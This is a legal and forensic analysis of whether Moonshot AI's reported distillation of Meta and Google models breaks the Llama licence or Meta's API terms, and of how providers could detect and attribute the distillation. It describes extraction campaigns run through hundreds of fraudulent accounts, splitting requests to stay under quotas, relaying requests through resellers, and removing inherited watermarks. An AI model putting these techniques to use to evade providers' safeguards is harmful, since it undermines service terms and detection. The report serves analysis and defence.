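### The user threshold, the acceptable use policy and termination

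Meta withholds the ordinary licence from very large companies. If a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before a Llama version came out, the company must ask Meta for a separate licence, and it has no rights to that version until Meta agrees. Llama 4 was released on 5 April 2025, so the limit applies to user numbers in March 2025, regardless of later growth.

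Moonshot was two years old that month, and 700 million people is about half the population of China, so Kimi alone very probably had fewer users than that. The uncertainty comes from the word "affiliates", which the licence does not define. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Moonshot, and Tencent's messaging app WeChat has more than a billion users. In business contracts, an affiliate is usually a company that controls another or has the same controlling owner. A minority investor without control would not normally qualify, so Moonshot is probably below the threshold. If Meta could show otherwise, Moonshot would have had no right to run Llama 4, which would matter much more than the name of its model.

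The licence also requires users to follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). The policy forbids uses such as weapons development, fraud and malware, but has no rule against distillation. It does forbid misleading people by presenting Llama's outputs as human work. Moonshot would break that rule if, for example, it told a customer that mathematicians had written the two million solutions. Merely not saying where the solutions came from would probably not break it.

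For multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, the policy withholds the licence from people who live in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). The restriction does not apply to Moonshot, because its principal place of business is Beijing, and renting computers in Europe, as it has reportedly been trying to do, would not change that. Meta says in its FAQ that a company from outside the EU may use developers in its EU office but that a separate EU-based affiliate may not take part in development, so the restriction would affect Moonshot only if it gave the work to an EU subsidiary.

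A less obvious risk is the Llama licence's requirement that licensees comply with trade laws when using the model. Constantin reports that since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed a US licence to serve Chinese AI companies above a set amount of computing power. If Moonshot generated Llama answers in a data centre that needed a US licence and lacked one, Meta could argue that this broke the Llama licence too. Moonshot would probably answer that the data centre was responsible for getting the US licence. Meta would also have to show where Moonshot ran the model, which it cannot see from its own systems.

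If Moonshot breaks any term, Meta may end the licence, and Moonshot must then delete the Llama Materials and stop using them. The licence defines these materials as Meta's model and documentation, so they don't include Llama's answers or Kimi. Moonshot would have to erase its copy of Llama 4, which it would hardly need once it had the two million solutions, but this clause would not require it to withdraw K4. To force a withdrawal, Meta would have to go to court, where it would matter whether ignoring the naming condition is copyright infringement or only a breach of contract.

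Another weakness for Meta is that the termination clause doesn't list the section with the naming condition among those that survive the end of the agreement. If Meta ended the licence before K4 came out, Moonshot could argue that it no longer had to put "Llama" in the model's name. Meta would answer that Moonshot had permission to train on Llama's outputs only in return for crediting Llama. Meta's answer seems fairer, but it could have avoided the argument by including that section in the list.

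### Whether Meta has enforced the condition

The best-known test involves DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. On 20 January 2025 it released its reasoning model R1 and a family of smaller models (Willison, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*). One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on answers from R1. Llama was the student here rather than the teacher, but the naming condition also applies to anyone who uses Llama itself to create a model, and this model's name contains "Llama" but begins with "DeepSeek".

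DeepSeek disclosed in its model description, which DeepInfra's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B* reproduces, that the model derives from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and was originally covered by the Llama 3.3 licence. Yet DeepSeek published the model under the MIT licence, a short open-source licence that lets people do almost anything with the material. Meta's *LLAMA 3.3 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* has conditions that the MIT licence lacks, and DeepSeek could not remove them from weights that began as Meta's. Someone who relied only on the MIT label could build on the model without learning of the naming condition.

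The breach has been visible in the model's name. Endor Labs' catalogue entry, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B*, gives the same name and the same MIT label. Meta may have complained privately without success, given DeepSeek permission, or decided that having "Llama" in the middle of the name was enough publicity.

A post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Consider renaming the model*, quotes Llama 3.3's naming condition to the publisher of a different model. Such a request has no legal force unless it comes from Meta, and Meta is not known to have relied on the condition in any lawsuit or takedown.

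Meta has taken action over Llama on other grounds. In March 2023, before Llama 2 existed, Meta (2023) sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright notice, which GitHub applied to a network of 403 repositories. More recently, the Heretic project took down its modified Llama models after receiving a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a Reddit post. Both disputes were about copies or modified versions of Meta's own material, which can be found by searching, whereas a model trained only on Llama's answers contains no such copy.

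This record suggests that Moonshot would run little risk by ignoring the condition, though DeepSeek's case is an imperfect guide. DeepSeek gave away a modified Llama that had Llama in its name. Meta would have more reason to object to Moonshot, which would be selling a flagship that competes with Meta's paid models and gives Llama no credit. Leaving one company alone also doesn't normally give another permission. Moonshot could still point to DeepSeek's model as a sign that Meta had never treated the name as important.

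### How likely it is that Moonshot used Llama

Llama doesn't fit the source's description of "latest releases" well, because Llama 4 was almost twenty months old when Reuters published its report. Meta's developer site now lists three Muse models ahead of Llama 4.

Llama 4 is also an unlikely substitute for GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that Moonshot distilled for K3.1 Pro, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. A developer already distilling a model that strong would gain little from one released in April 2025. Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models Meta released that month, has 400 billion parameters, according to *The Llama 4 Herd*. K3 has seven times as many, which also suggests that Moonshot would gain little from Maverick, though size is only a rough guide to ability.

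The timing is also odd if other companies' safeguards prompted the change. Llama has no such safeguards once a developer has downloaded it, so Moonshot could have trained on Llama 3.1's answers at any time since July 2024, and nothing OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026 made Llama newly useful.

Moonshot might still use Llama for simple work in bulk. A developer can have an older model rephrase web pages, translate text or sort documents by subject, and the results can be good training data even if the older model is weaker than the one being trained. Llama is free to download, but Moonshot's own earlier Kimi models could do the same work without requiring it to name anything after Llama.

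The chance that Llama was the main Meta model in the reported distillation is probably less than one in ten. Minor use is more plausible, and even that would require Moonshot to include "Llama" in its model's name, because the licence sets no minimum. If Moonshot trained on Meta's newest models, though, the permission in the Llama licence would not apply, because it covers only Llama.

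## Whether training on Muse outputs breaks Meta's API terms

If Moonshot collected answers from a Muse model through Meta's API and trained Kimi on them, it almost certainly broke Meta's terms. Those terms are clearer than Google's because they name distillation and restrict the answers themselves. But Meta also released a large Muse model for download six weeks before the Reuters report, and a developer can get that model's answers without using Meta's API.

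### Meta's latest models in November 2026

Meta released several models in the three months before the report. It announced Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September for developers who use the Meta Model API or Muse Code, Meta's programming tool (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). It released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October, and Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable models. Developers can use Muse Wonder through the API, but they need a Muse Code subscription for Muse Wonder Full (*Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*). All three models are closed.

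Three days after Wonder, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), developers can download it from Hugging Face and three cloud companies, or send requests to it through seven outside hosts. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026) reports that Meta rates it below Wonder. A much smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, has 30 billion parameters.

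Wonder is the closer substitute for the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Moonshot had reportedly relied on, but Spark Open is easier to collect training data from. A company that runs Spark Open on its own machines can see all of its reasoning and record the probability it gave to each possible next token. Those probabilities can be more useful for training another model than the text alone. The source's remark about Meta's latest releases fits both models.

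### How the Llama API became the Meta Model API

Until July 2026, Meta's API for developers was called the Llama API. ConductAtlas' *Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) recorded on 9 July that Meta had renamed it the Meta Model API and rewritten the terms to cover Meta's models in general. Meta dropped the rule that shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so it doesn't matter here whether Tencent counts as Moonshot's affiliate. It also dropped a rule that barred developers in the European Union from using multimodal models.

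The July terms banned training competing models. ConductAtlas does not list the ban among the changes, so the Llama API terms may already have included a similar one. In any case, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* launched the new API alongside the model, and developers who signed up accepted the ban from the start.

Meta has since issued a version dated 5 August, another in September, and two more dated 2 and 9 October. ConductAtlas' *Meta may use Content to provide Services* (2026) summarises the September and 2 October revisions and mentions no change to the ban in either. If Moonshot used Wonder, which came out on 12 October, the 9 October version or a later one would apply. The August wording is a good guide to what Moonshot accepted, but a court would apply the later text.

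### The ban on training and on collecting answers

ConductAtlas (2026) compares the July and August texts. In July, customers agreed not to use outputs to "train, fine-tune, distill, or otherwise improve or create" a model that competes with Meta's models or services, unless Meta had authorised it in writing. Kimi competes with Muse, much as it does with Gemini, because developers can pay for either Kimi or Muse.

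Moonshot's best argument against Google fails under this wording, because Meta restricts what customers do with the answers as well as how they use the service. If Moonshot's support staff had used Muse for the translations in the earlier Gemini example, and an engineer had later trained Kimi on those translations, Moonshot would have broken Meta's terms even though nobody had planned it.

Meta also forbids customers to "systematically collect Outputs" to build training data for competing models, so it wouldn't have to show that Moonshot had trained anything. If a script saved a million Muse answers to train Kimi K4, the breach would begin when the script started running. An engineer who copied a few answers by hand probably wouldn't be collecting systematically, but training K4 on them would still break the ban on training.

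In August, Meta widened several of the July terms:

| Subject | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Building a competitor | Customers may not train a competing model on outputs | Customers also may not use the service itself to train one, or help others to do so |
| Collecting training data for a competitor | Covers outputs | Covers outputs "or other data" |
| Use in places Meta has not approved | Covers the service and products built on it | Also covers outputs |
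| After the contract ends | The prohibitions are not on the list of terms that survive | The prohibitions survive |

The reference to other data matters most for Muse Code. Suppose Moonshot gave it 20,000 broken programs, recorded every file it opened and every test it ran, and trained K4 to repair programs the same way. Under the July terms, Moonshot could have argued that a log of commands run on its own computers was not an "output", which Meta defines as a response from the service. That argument would now be very weak, because in August Meta added "Actions", its term for what the service does on a customer's behalf, and extended the ban on collecting to other data.

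In August, Meta closed another gap by making the ban on training survive the end of the contract. Under the July terms, Moonshot could have saved a million answers, ended the agreement by deleting its account, and claimed that it was free to train on the answers. Meta could still have objected to Moonshot collecting them, because that would have happened while the contract was in force. The Llama licence, by contrast, still omits its naming condition from the terms that survive.

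### What Moonshot could say in its defence

Moonshot could say that it used Muse only to test Kimi. Meta allows customers to use the service or its outputs "solely for evaluation, benchmarking, or quality assessment" of their own systems. Moonshot could give Muse Wonder and K4 the same 5,000 programming problems and compare their scores. If K4 did badly on databases, Moonshot's engineers could write more training material about databases themselves. The test would have influenced K4's training, but companies test their models to improve them, and the exception would be nearly worthless if it did not allow that.

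The defence fails once Moonshot uses Muse's judgements for training. If Wonder graded K4's draft answers and Moonshot trained K4 on the drafts with the highest grades, the grading would not be "solely" for quality assessment, because Moonshot would also be using it to improve a competing model. The same is true of distillation, so the exception does not help if Moonshot was distilling, as the source told Reuters.

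Meta forbids customers to publish, without its written permission, evaluations of its service that promote a competing product. Moonshot would break this term if it ran genuine tests through the API and then, without permission, advertised K4 with a chart showing that it had beaten Wonder, even if it had not trained on any of the answers.

Meta's terms also say that customers own their outputs, but this helps Moonshot no more than Google's similar statement does. Meta treats owning outputs and being allowed to train on them as separate matters. Customers of its cheaper "Discounted" models own their outputs, yet they agree that Meta may train its models on them. Ownership might matter if Moonshot passed the outputs to a company that had never accepted the terms, because Meta could not claim to own the text.

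The prohibitions also do not apply where the law forbids them. Moonshot might find a country whose law does not let Meta restrict training in this way, but the terms require a customer relying on this exception to notify Meta in advance, which a company that collected answers quietly could hardly have done.

### Extraction and technical limits

Meta's extraction clause bars customers from deriving its underlying models or weights, including through "systematic querying" or any method meant to "reconstruct or approximate" proprietary parts of the service. Google's clause has no equivalent of "approximate", so Meta has a stronger argument than Google that ordinary distillation counts as extraction. A Kimi model trained on Muse's answers would approximate Muse's behavior, and Moonshot would have built it by sending Muse many queries.

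The argument is still not easy to make, because Moonshot would not learn Muse's weights or design from the answers. Meta also has little reason to make it, since a neighbouring clause explicitly bans distillation. If Moonshot had tried to obtain hidden reasoning traces, Meta could use both the extraction clause and another term that bars customers from extracting any data the terms do not expressly let them have.

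The terms also bar customers from evading rate limits, usage quotas or other technical safeguards, and from using far more computing power than their authorised use justifies. If Moonshot spread its requests over fifty accounts to keep each under its quota, it would break the rule on evasion even if every answer was for testing. No published report says that Moonshot evaded any of Meta's limits.

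### Use from China

Customers may use the API only in places permitted by a separate document, Meta's Model Designation and Geographic Use Policy. If that policy excludes mainland China, as Google's list of regions does, a Moonshot engineer who called the API from Beijing would have broken the terms, whatever the purpose. Even if the policy permits China, the ban on training still applies.

The August revision makes a geographic exclusion harder to work around. The July terms' geographic clause covered the service and products built on it, but not outputs. A Moonshot affiliate in Singapore, assuming Meta permits use there, could therefore have queried Muse and sent the answers to Beijing without breaching that clause. The August terms also bar customers from accessing or using outputs in unapproved places. If China is unapproved, the affiliate's requests would still comply, but engineers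 in Beijing would breach the terms by opening the answers.

### Keys, contractors and resellers

An API key is a code that identifies the account behind each request. Since July, Meta has forbidden customers from giving a key to a third party or using the API on a third party's behalf. Customers may still build products that give their own users access to Muse, such as a travel app that uses it to answer questions.

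Under that allowance, a reseller that only passed its customers' requests to Muse could have described itself as such a product. According to ConductAtlas's summary, Meta changed the terms in September to bar customers from sharing keys or reselling access through aggregators, gateways or proxies without its written permission. Sharing keys was already banned, but the explicit ban on reselling leaves a gateway without Meta's permission very little basis for claiming that its service is allowed.

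A reseller that supplied Moonshot without permission would therefore be in breach even if it did not know what Moonshot wanted the answers for. If it did know, it would also have helped someone else train a competitor, which Meta has forbidden since August.

It is less clear whether the terms bind Moonshot itself. Meta treats anyone who uses any part of the service as having accepted the terms, and it requires customers to make their users comply. Meta could therefore argue that Moonshot accepted the terms by sending requests through the reseller. Courts are often reluctant to bind someone who had no fair notice of a contract, but Moonshot sells its own model through an API, so it would have trouble claiming that it did not expect Meta to have terms.

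If Moonshot hired a contractor to collect the answers, Meta has a more direct argument. Meta's terms define the customer to include any company the person is using the API for. The contractor promises that it has authority to bind that company, and if Moonshot gave it that authority, Moonshot is bound too. If Moonshot didn't, Meta's contract is with the contractor, which broke the terms by acting for someone else and by collecting the answers.

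### Closed Muse models outside Meta's API

Meta also lets some cloud companies offer its models to their own customers, and on 2 October it added an exhibit to the API terms to cover this access. Under the exhibit, as ConductAtlas describes it, the sections on accounts and keys, discounted services, and fees do not apply, but the prohibitions still do. The ban on training therefore appears to apply to a customer who uses Wonder through an authorised cloud. Meta says it does not receive these customers' prompts or answers, which would make a breach harder for it to notice.

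Wonder Full is available only to Muse Code subscribers. Since September, the API terms have covered a subscription to Meta's coding tool, presumably Muse Code, whose keys may be used only inside that tool and within usage limits. If Moonshot used such a key in a script that collected answers in bulk, it would break both the restriction on the key and the ban on collecting them.

Meta's consumer products have different terms from its API. Meta's general terms place its AI products under separate Meta AI terms, which ConductAtlas (2026) also tracks, and these govern what a person may do with answers from the Meta AI assistant or the Muse app. In mid-October Meta announced that Wonder would soon power features in Muse, starting with paying subscribers. By late November the app may therefore have offered another way to reach Wonder, although collecting millions of answers through an app made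 for conversation would be slow.

### Spark Open and Glimmer

The API terms do not appear to govern Spark Open when Moonshot runs it on its own machines. They do cover some software that customers install, but they forbid modifying it. Meta is very unlikely to have meant that rule for Spark Open, since it encourages developers to tune the model. If Moonshot used an outside host, the host's terms would apply alongside Meta's licence. Meta names OpenRouter, an aggregator, as one of the hosts, so buying Spark Open's answers through a middleman would not be suspicious in itself.

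Meta released Spark Open under the Muse Model License, which it says has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. The announcement does not mention training on outputs. If the licence follows Llama 4's, Moonshot may train on Spark Open's outputs but must follow a rule about the new model's name. If it carries over the API terms' ban on such training, Moonshot breaches it even if it runs Spark Open on its own machines. If the licence does not restrict outputs, Moonshot may train on them freely.

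The phrase "many developers" also suggests that some developers, most likely large companies, do not get the model for free. If Moonshot is one of them, it might need a paid agreement to use Spark Open for Kimi at all.

Glimmer would raise the same questions under its own licence, but it matters less here because a 30-billion-parameter model would be a strange replacement for the best American models, especially for Moonshot, whose own K3 has more than ninety times as many parameters.

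Spark Open therefore weakens any accusation that relies on the API terms. Meta would have to show both that Kimi learned from Muse and that the answers it learned from came from a Muse model covered by those terms.

### Why the Llama licence gives a different answer

In the earlier example, Moonshot could collect two million mathematics solutions from Llama 4, train K4 on them and sell K4, provided that its name began with "Llama". If Muse Wonder had written the solutions instead, Moonshot would break the API terms when it began collecting them and again when it trained K4 on them. Naming the model "Muse Kimi K4" would not help, because Meta does not permit this use of Muse outputs in return for credit.

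Meta's API terms and the Llama 4 licence could conflict. If Moonshot used Llama 4 through the API, the terms would forbid training that the licence allows. Moonshot would have a good defence, because the API prohibitions do not apply where Meta has "expressly permitted" the conduct, and the licence explicitly permits it. Meta could answer that the licence covers only copies people run themselves. Moonshot could avoid the dispute by downloading Llama 4.

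Meta has changed its position twice. With Llama 3.1, it lifted its original ban on training other models on its models' outputs, but it now forbids competitors that use Muse through its API from doing this. Part of the reason is probably commercial. Meta gave Llama away and could not see who was training on its answers, so a ban was hard to enforce, and requiring credit at least brought good publicity. Meta charges for Wonder's answers, and a competitor's model trained on them could take paying customers. Meta still permits training on Llama's outputs, and repeats this in an FAQ on the site where it offers Muse.

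## How Google or Meta could show that Moonshot did it

Google or Meta might have to prove that someone collected a model's answers in bulk, that Moonshot was responsible, and that Moonshot trained Kimi on those answers. Google could probably prove bulk collection from its own records. Proving that Moonshot was responsible would be harder, and proving that it trained Kimi on the answers would be harder still without Moonshot's files or a witness. By the end of November 2026, neither company had published evidence of any of the three.

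Some complaints would not require proof of training, because Moonshot could break Meta's ban on systematic collection, or Google's competing-model clause, before it trained anything. The questions Moonshot asked the models may reveal its purpose. To rely on the naming condition in the Llama licence, though, Meta would have to prove the training.

### Proving bulk collection

A provider would start with its own logs, but a single request rarely reveals distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with full reasoning. Any office worker might write that prompt, but Anthropic treats it as a sign of distillation when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

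Google or Meta would need to compare accounts with one another, not just count each account's requests. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts fitting one extraction pattern from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July 2026. That averages four prompts per user over two days, which would look unremarkable on any one account, so OpenAI had to compare users to see a campaign. By 28 July, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users.

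Comparing users can also flag innocent customers. A bank that has Gemini sort 50,000 complaints sends the same instruction 50,000 times, and a university team testing Gemini on a standard set of mathematics problems looks a little like a developer collecting solutions. But the bank would normally use one account in its own name. Repetition is much more suspicious when it comes from hundreds of accounts that share a payment method and send requests on the same timetable, as Anthropic says DeepSeek's did.

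Google detected a campaign of this kind against Gemini while it was still running. In February 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, described more than 100,000 prompts that sought Gemini's full reasoning. Google thought the range of questions suggested that the senders wanted to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. It attributed such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, but did not name Moonshot. Google can evidently recognise bulk collection, but it may be less able or less willing to identify who is responsible.

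Chinese developers are rushing to distil the latest Gemini models because Anthropic and OpenAI have cracked down, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, which cites people with direct knowledge. This fits what the Reuters source said about Moonshot's motive, and it comes from a different newsroom, although the same people could have spoken to both. If many Chinese companies are collecting Gemini answers at once, Google can't show that Moonshot did it just by finding a large collection.

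### Connecting the accounts to Moonshot

Google or Meta could look up the customer if Moonshot had opened an account in its own name, but accusations from other American companies suggest that identifying Moonshot would be harder.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that Moonshot had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts to make more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. The requests focused on coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools. Anthropic named Moonshot because request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it did not publish the metadata. If the match was as close as Anthropic says, it is good evidence, because an unrelated customer would have little reason to leave details that pointed to those staff.

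Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives a much larger figure of over 23 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic also says that Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted reasoning from them to train its models.

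A request that Moonshot relays to serve a customer is not necessarily a request for training data. At the rate Anthropic observed, relaying for all three months would account for about 2.8 million exchanges, or 12% of the total. The real share could be higher or lower, because Anthropic described only one period. If Google or Meta relied on the number of requests to show Moonshot's purpose, they would need to separate the two uses. Selling a rival's answers under the Kimi name would also raise problems under their terms.

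Anthropic says it has high confidence in the September attribution but does not give its specific grounds for naming Moonshot. Anthropic also reports two cases that show why attribution in general calls for caution. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who had identified only the pool could have blamed the wrong company. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. If Moonshot had bought Gemini answers in the same way, Google's logs would identify the people who asked the questions or the seller, and might contain no trace of Moonshot.

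OpenAI's accusation is narrower. Erard (2026), in *OpenAI dispara contra los creadores de Kimi por supuestamente copiar su IA*, quotes OpenAI as attributing a core part of the activity to people linked to Moonshot, while saying it was unclear whether all the operators were one actor. Johnson describes them as working on Moonshot's behalf. The difference matters for a contract claim because an employee who used a personal account out of curiosity would be linked to Moonshot without working on its behalf. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for either description and declined to share more, citing security.

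OpenAI was also slow to name anyone. *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, considered it too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI spotted the first suspicious activity on 1 July and published its attribution on 30 September. Google and Meta could easily need as long, so their silence in the days after the Reuters report is weak evidence that they found nothing.

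Insiders can provide evidence that logs can't, because they may know what went into Kimi's training data, which no outside company can see. In October the technology publication The Information reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. The Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle relayed that report, so it isn't independent confirmation. Readers can't judge what The Information's sources saw or why they talked, and the claim concerns OpenAI's model, not Google's or Meta's.

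On 8 September the NSA, an American intelligence agency, issued the notice with two other US agencies, accusing six Chinese companies of distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which American models each company targeted. If Gemini appears in Moonshot's entry, the agencies had linked Moonshot to it more than eleven weeks before the Reuters report. But the entry would concern earlier conduct, so Google would still need to establish what Moonshot did in the autumn.

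The accusers all have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Moonshot, and Anthropic supports the export controls that limit Moonshot's access to chips. China's commerce ministry responded to the September notice by saying that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. That is true, but it doesn't address who opened particular accounts. Together, the accusations make it quite likely that people at Moonshot collected answers from American models in 2026. They also make the claim about Google and Meta more believable, but they don't prove it.

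### The White House claim about Kimi K3

An accusation that names a model and a product can be easier both to test and to get wrong. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation. Moonshot told Chinese media that month that K3's performance did not come from distillation. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026).

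The most specific objection was about timing, since Fable became publicly available on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, said there was not enough time to distil that much data, train a model and release it. Shen quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joking that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a matter for Guinness World Records. Other researchers called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and complained that the officials had not justified it.

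Fable can't be the source of most of K3's training, which must have begun long before July, but the dates still allow for a small amount of late training on Fable's answers. Anthropic measured nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak of Alibaba's campaign, so a developer with similar access could collect millions of answers within days and use them to adjust a nearly finished model. The objection also holds only if Moonshot had no access to Fable before 1 July. Still, Kratsios, who made the claim, offered no public evidence of either late training on Fable or earlier access to it.

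Anthropic's September account doesn't support the detail about Fable either. It connects Moonshot with Opus, a different class of Claude model, and doesn't mention Fable in Moonshot's case. Most of the May-to-July period came before K3's launch, so the objection about dates is much weaker for Opus. Kratsios may have been roughly right about Moonshot and Claude but wrong about the model, or he may have had unpublished information. Google and Meta could also be right about Moonshot but wrong about which of their models it used.

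### How much training data 23 million exchanges would provide

The number of tokens in the exchanges gives some idea of where in Kimi's training they could matter. Anthropic did not give a length for the exchanges, so suppose that each provided 2,000 tokens of usable text:

$$23{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}000 = 46{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

That is 46 billion tokens. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens for the pretraining of Kimi K2, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). The exchanges would make up about 0.3% of that, or one token in 337. Changing the assumed length doesn't alter the conclusion much:

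| Assumed tokens per exchange | Total | Share of Kimi K2's pretraining corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11.5 billion | 0.07% |
| 2,000 | 46 billion | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 230 billion | 1.5% |

K2 is a year older than K3, and Moonshot may have used more text for later models, which would make the share even smaller. So Claude's answers could not have supplied most of the text from which a Kimi model learned languages and general facts.

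They could matter a great deal in post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. Post-training requires far fewer examples than pretraining. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to train the Llama-based model discussed earlier, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Moonshot could have discarded 95% of the exchanges and still had 1.15 million. Anthropic also says that, in its own research, fewer exchanges than Chinese companies had collected were enough to significantly improve a model's coding, reasoning and tool use. Anthropic has not published enough detail for outsiders to check this result, but DeepSeek's experience makes it plausible.

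Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that distillation explains the quality of models like K3. SiliconANGLE quotes him as arguing that distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the best American ones and depend more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. If copying answers were enough, he argues, other developers could easily catch up with K3 by training on its answers. This is a good argument against distillation as the main cause of K3's quality, but a weaker one against the claim that distillation improved particular skills.

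A developer can also use another company's model in reinforcement learning, to write the tasks or grade the attempts. If Moonshot used Gemini only as a grader, a test for Gemini's wording in Kimi's answers would find nothing.

### Why a model that calls itself Gemini proves little

People often ask a new model which company made it, and publish the answer if it names a rival. If Kimi answered "I am Gemini", that would be a reason to investigate, but there are several innocent explanations. For example, the public web contains many copied conversations in which Gemini introduces itself, and a model trained on ordinary web pages may have learned to answer the same way.

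Wiggers (2024) reported in *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* that Google's own model, Gemini, also sometimes misidentified itself. When asked in Mandarin, it said it was the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that Google had distilled Baidu's model.

If Moonshot sometimes relayed customers' questions to another company's model, as Anthropic claims, an answer in the Kimi app that began "I am Claude" might have come from Claude itself. That would be evidence of relaying, not of training. Investigators should therefore test weights that they have downloaded and run themselves, so that they know which model is answering.

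If Kimi doesn't identify itself as Gemini, that proves just as little, because Moonshot could remove every mention of Gemini from the training data with a simple text search, or train Kimi on a few hundred examples in which it gives its own name.

### Comparing a model's style with its suspected teacher's

Statistical tests look for resemblances that are harder to remove than a name. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa and colleagues trained small models on answers from several larger ones, then tried to identify from each small model's writing which larger model had taught it. Shared words and phrases were unreliable, but grammatical patterns, such as how often an adjective follows a particular sequence of other parts of speech, worked better.

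The method picks the most likely teacher from a list, which is a serious limitation here. If Moonshot trained Kimi on answers from Claude, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini, as the various reports suggest, Kimi's style might resemble all three. If the list left out the true teacher, the method would still pick a model that was on it.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić and colleagues measured error rates for a similar problem, detecting whether one model is a modified copy of another. They compared how often the suspect and the supposed original chose the same next token for a set of prompts, and used unrelated models to learn how much agreement to expect by chance. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the pairs that the test flagged were related, and it found 80 to 90% of the related pairs.

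Those figures are probably too optimistic for Kimi. A modified copy starts with the original's weights, whereas a distilled model has only some training text in common with the original. The largest models in the study also had about 4 billion parameters, while K3 has 2.8 trillion. A resemblance to Gemini would help justify a closer look, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

### Watermarks that survive training

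A provider can get stronger evidence by watermarking its answers before anyone collects them. A text watermark is a slight statistical preference in the choice of words. In one common design, the provider uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as "green". It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green tokens. Someone with the key can count the green tokens, though a reader wouldn't notice them.

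A model trained on enough watermarked text can pick up the preference. Suppose Google holds the key and scores $T$ tokens that Kimi has written, of which $S$ are green. If Kimi never learned the watermark, about a quarter should be green, and the test measures how far the count departs from that:

$$z = \frac{S - 0.25\,T}{\sqrt{T \times 0.25 \times 0.75}}$$

In 1,000 tokens, Google would expect 250 green ones by chance. Finding 270 gives $z \approx 1.5$, which chance would produce about 7 times in 100. In 10,000 tokens with the same proportion, Google would find 2,700 instead of 2,500. That gives $z \approx 4.6$, which chance would produce about once in 500,000 tests. Google could therefore detect even a very faint preference for green tokens if it collected enough text, though it must avoid counting repeated phrases as new evidence.

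Sander and colleagues tried this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on instructions and answers, some of which a watermarked model had written. With access to the trained model's weights, they could detect the watermark when only 5% of the training text carried it, with a false-alarm probability below one in 100,000. Post-training is therefore the best place to look, because the exchanges in the earlier estimate would be far less than 5% of a pretraining corpus but could easily be a larger share of the post-training data.

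A negative result would not clear Moonshot. Pan and colleagues found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) that a developer can remove an inherited watermark and keep the skills its model gained from distillation. Long training on other text would probably weaken the watermark too.

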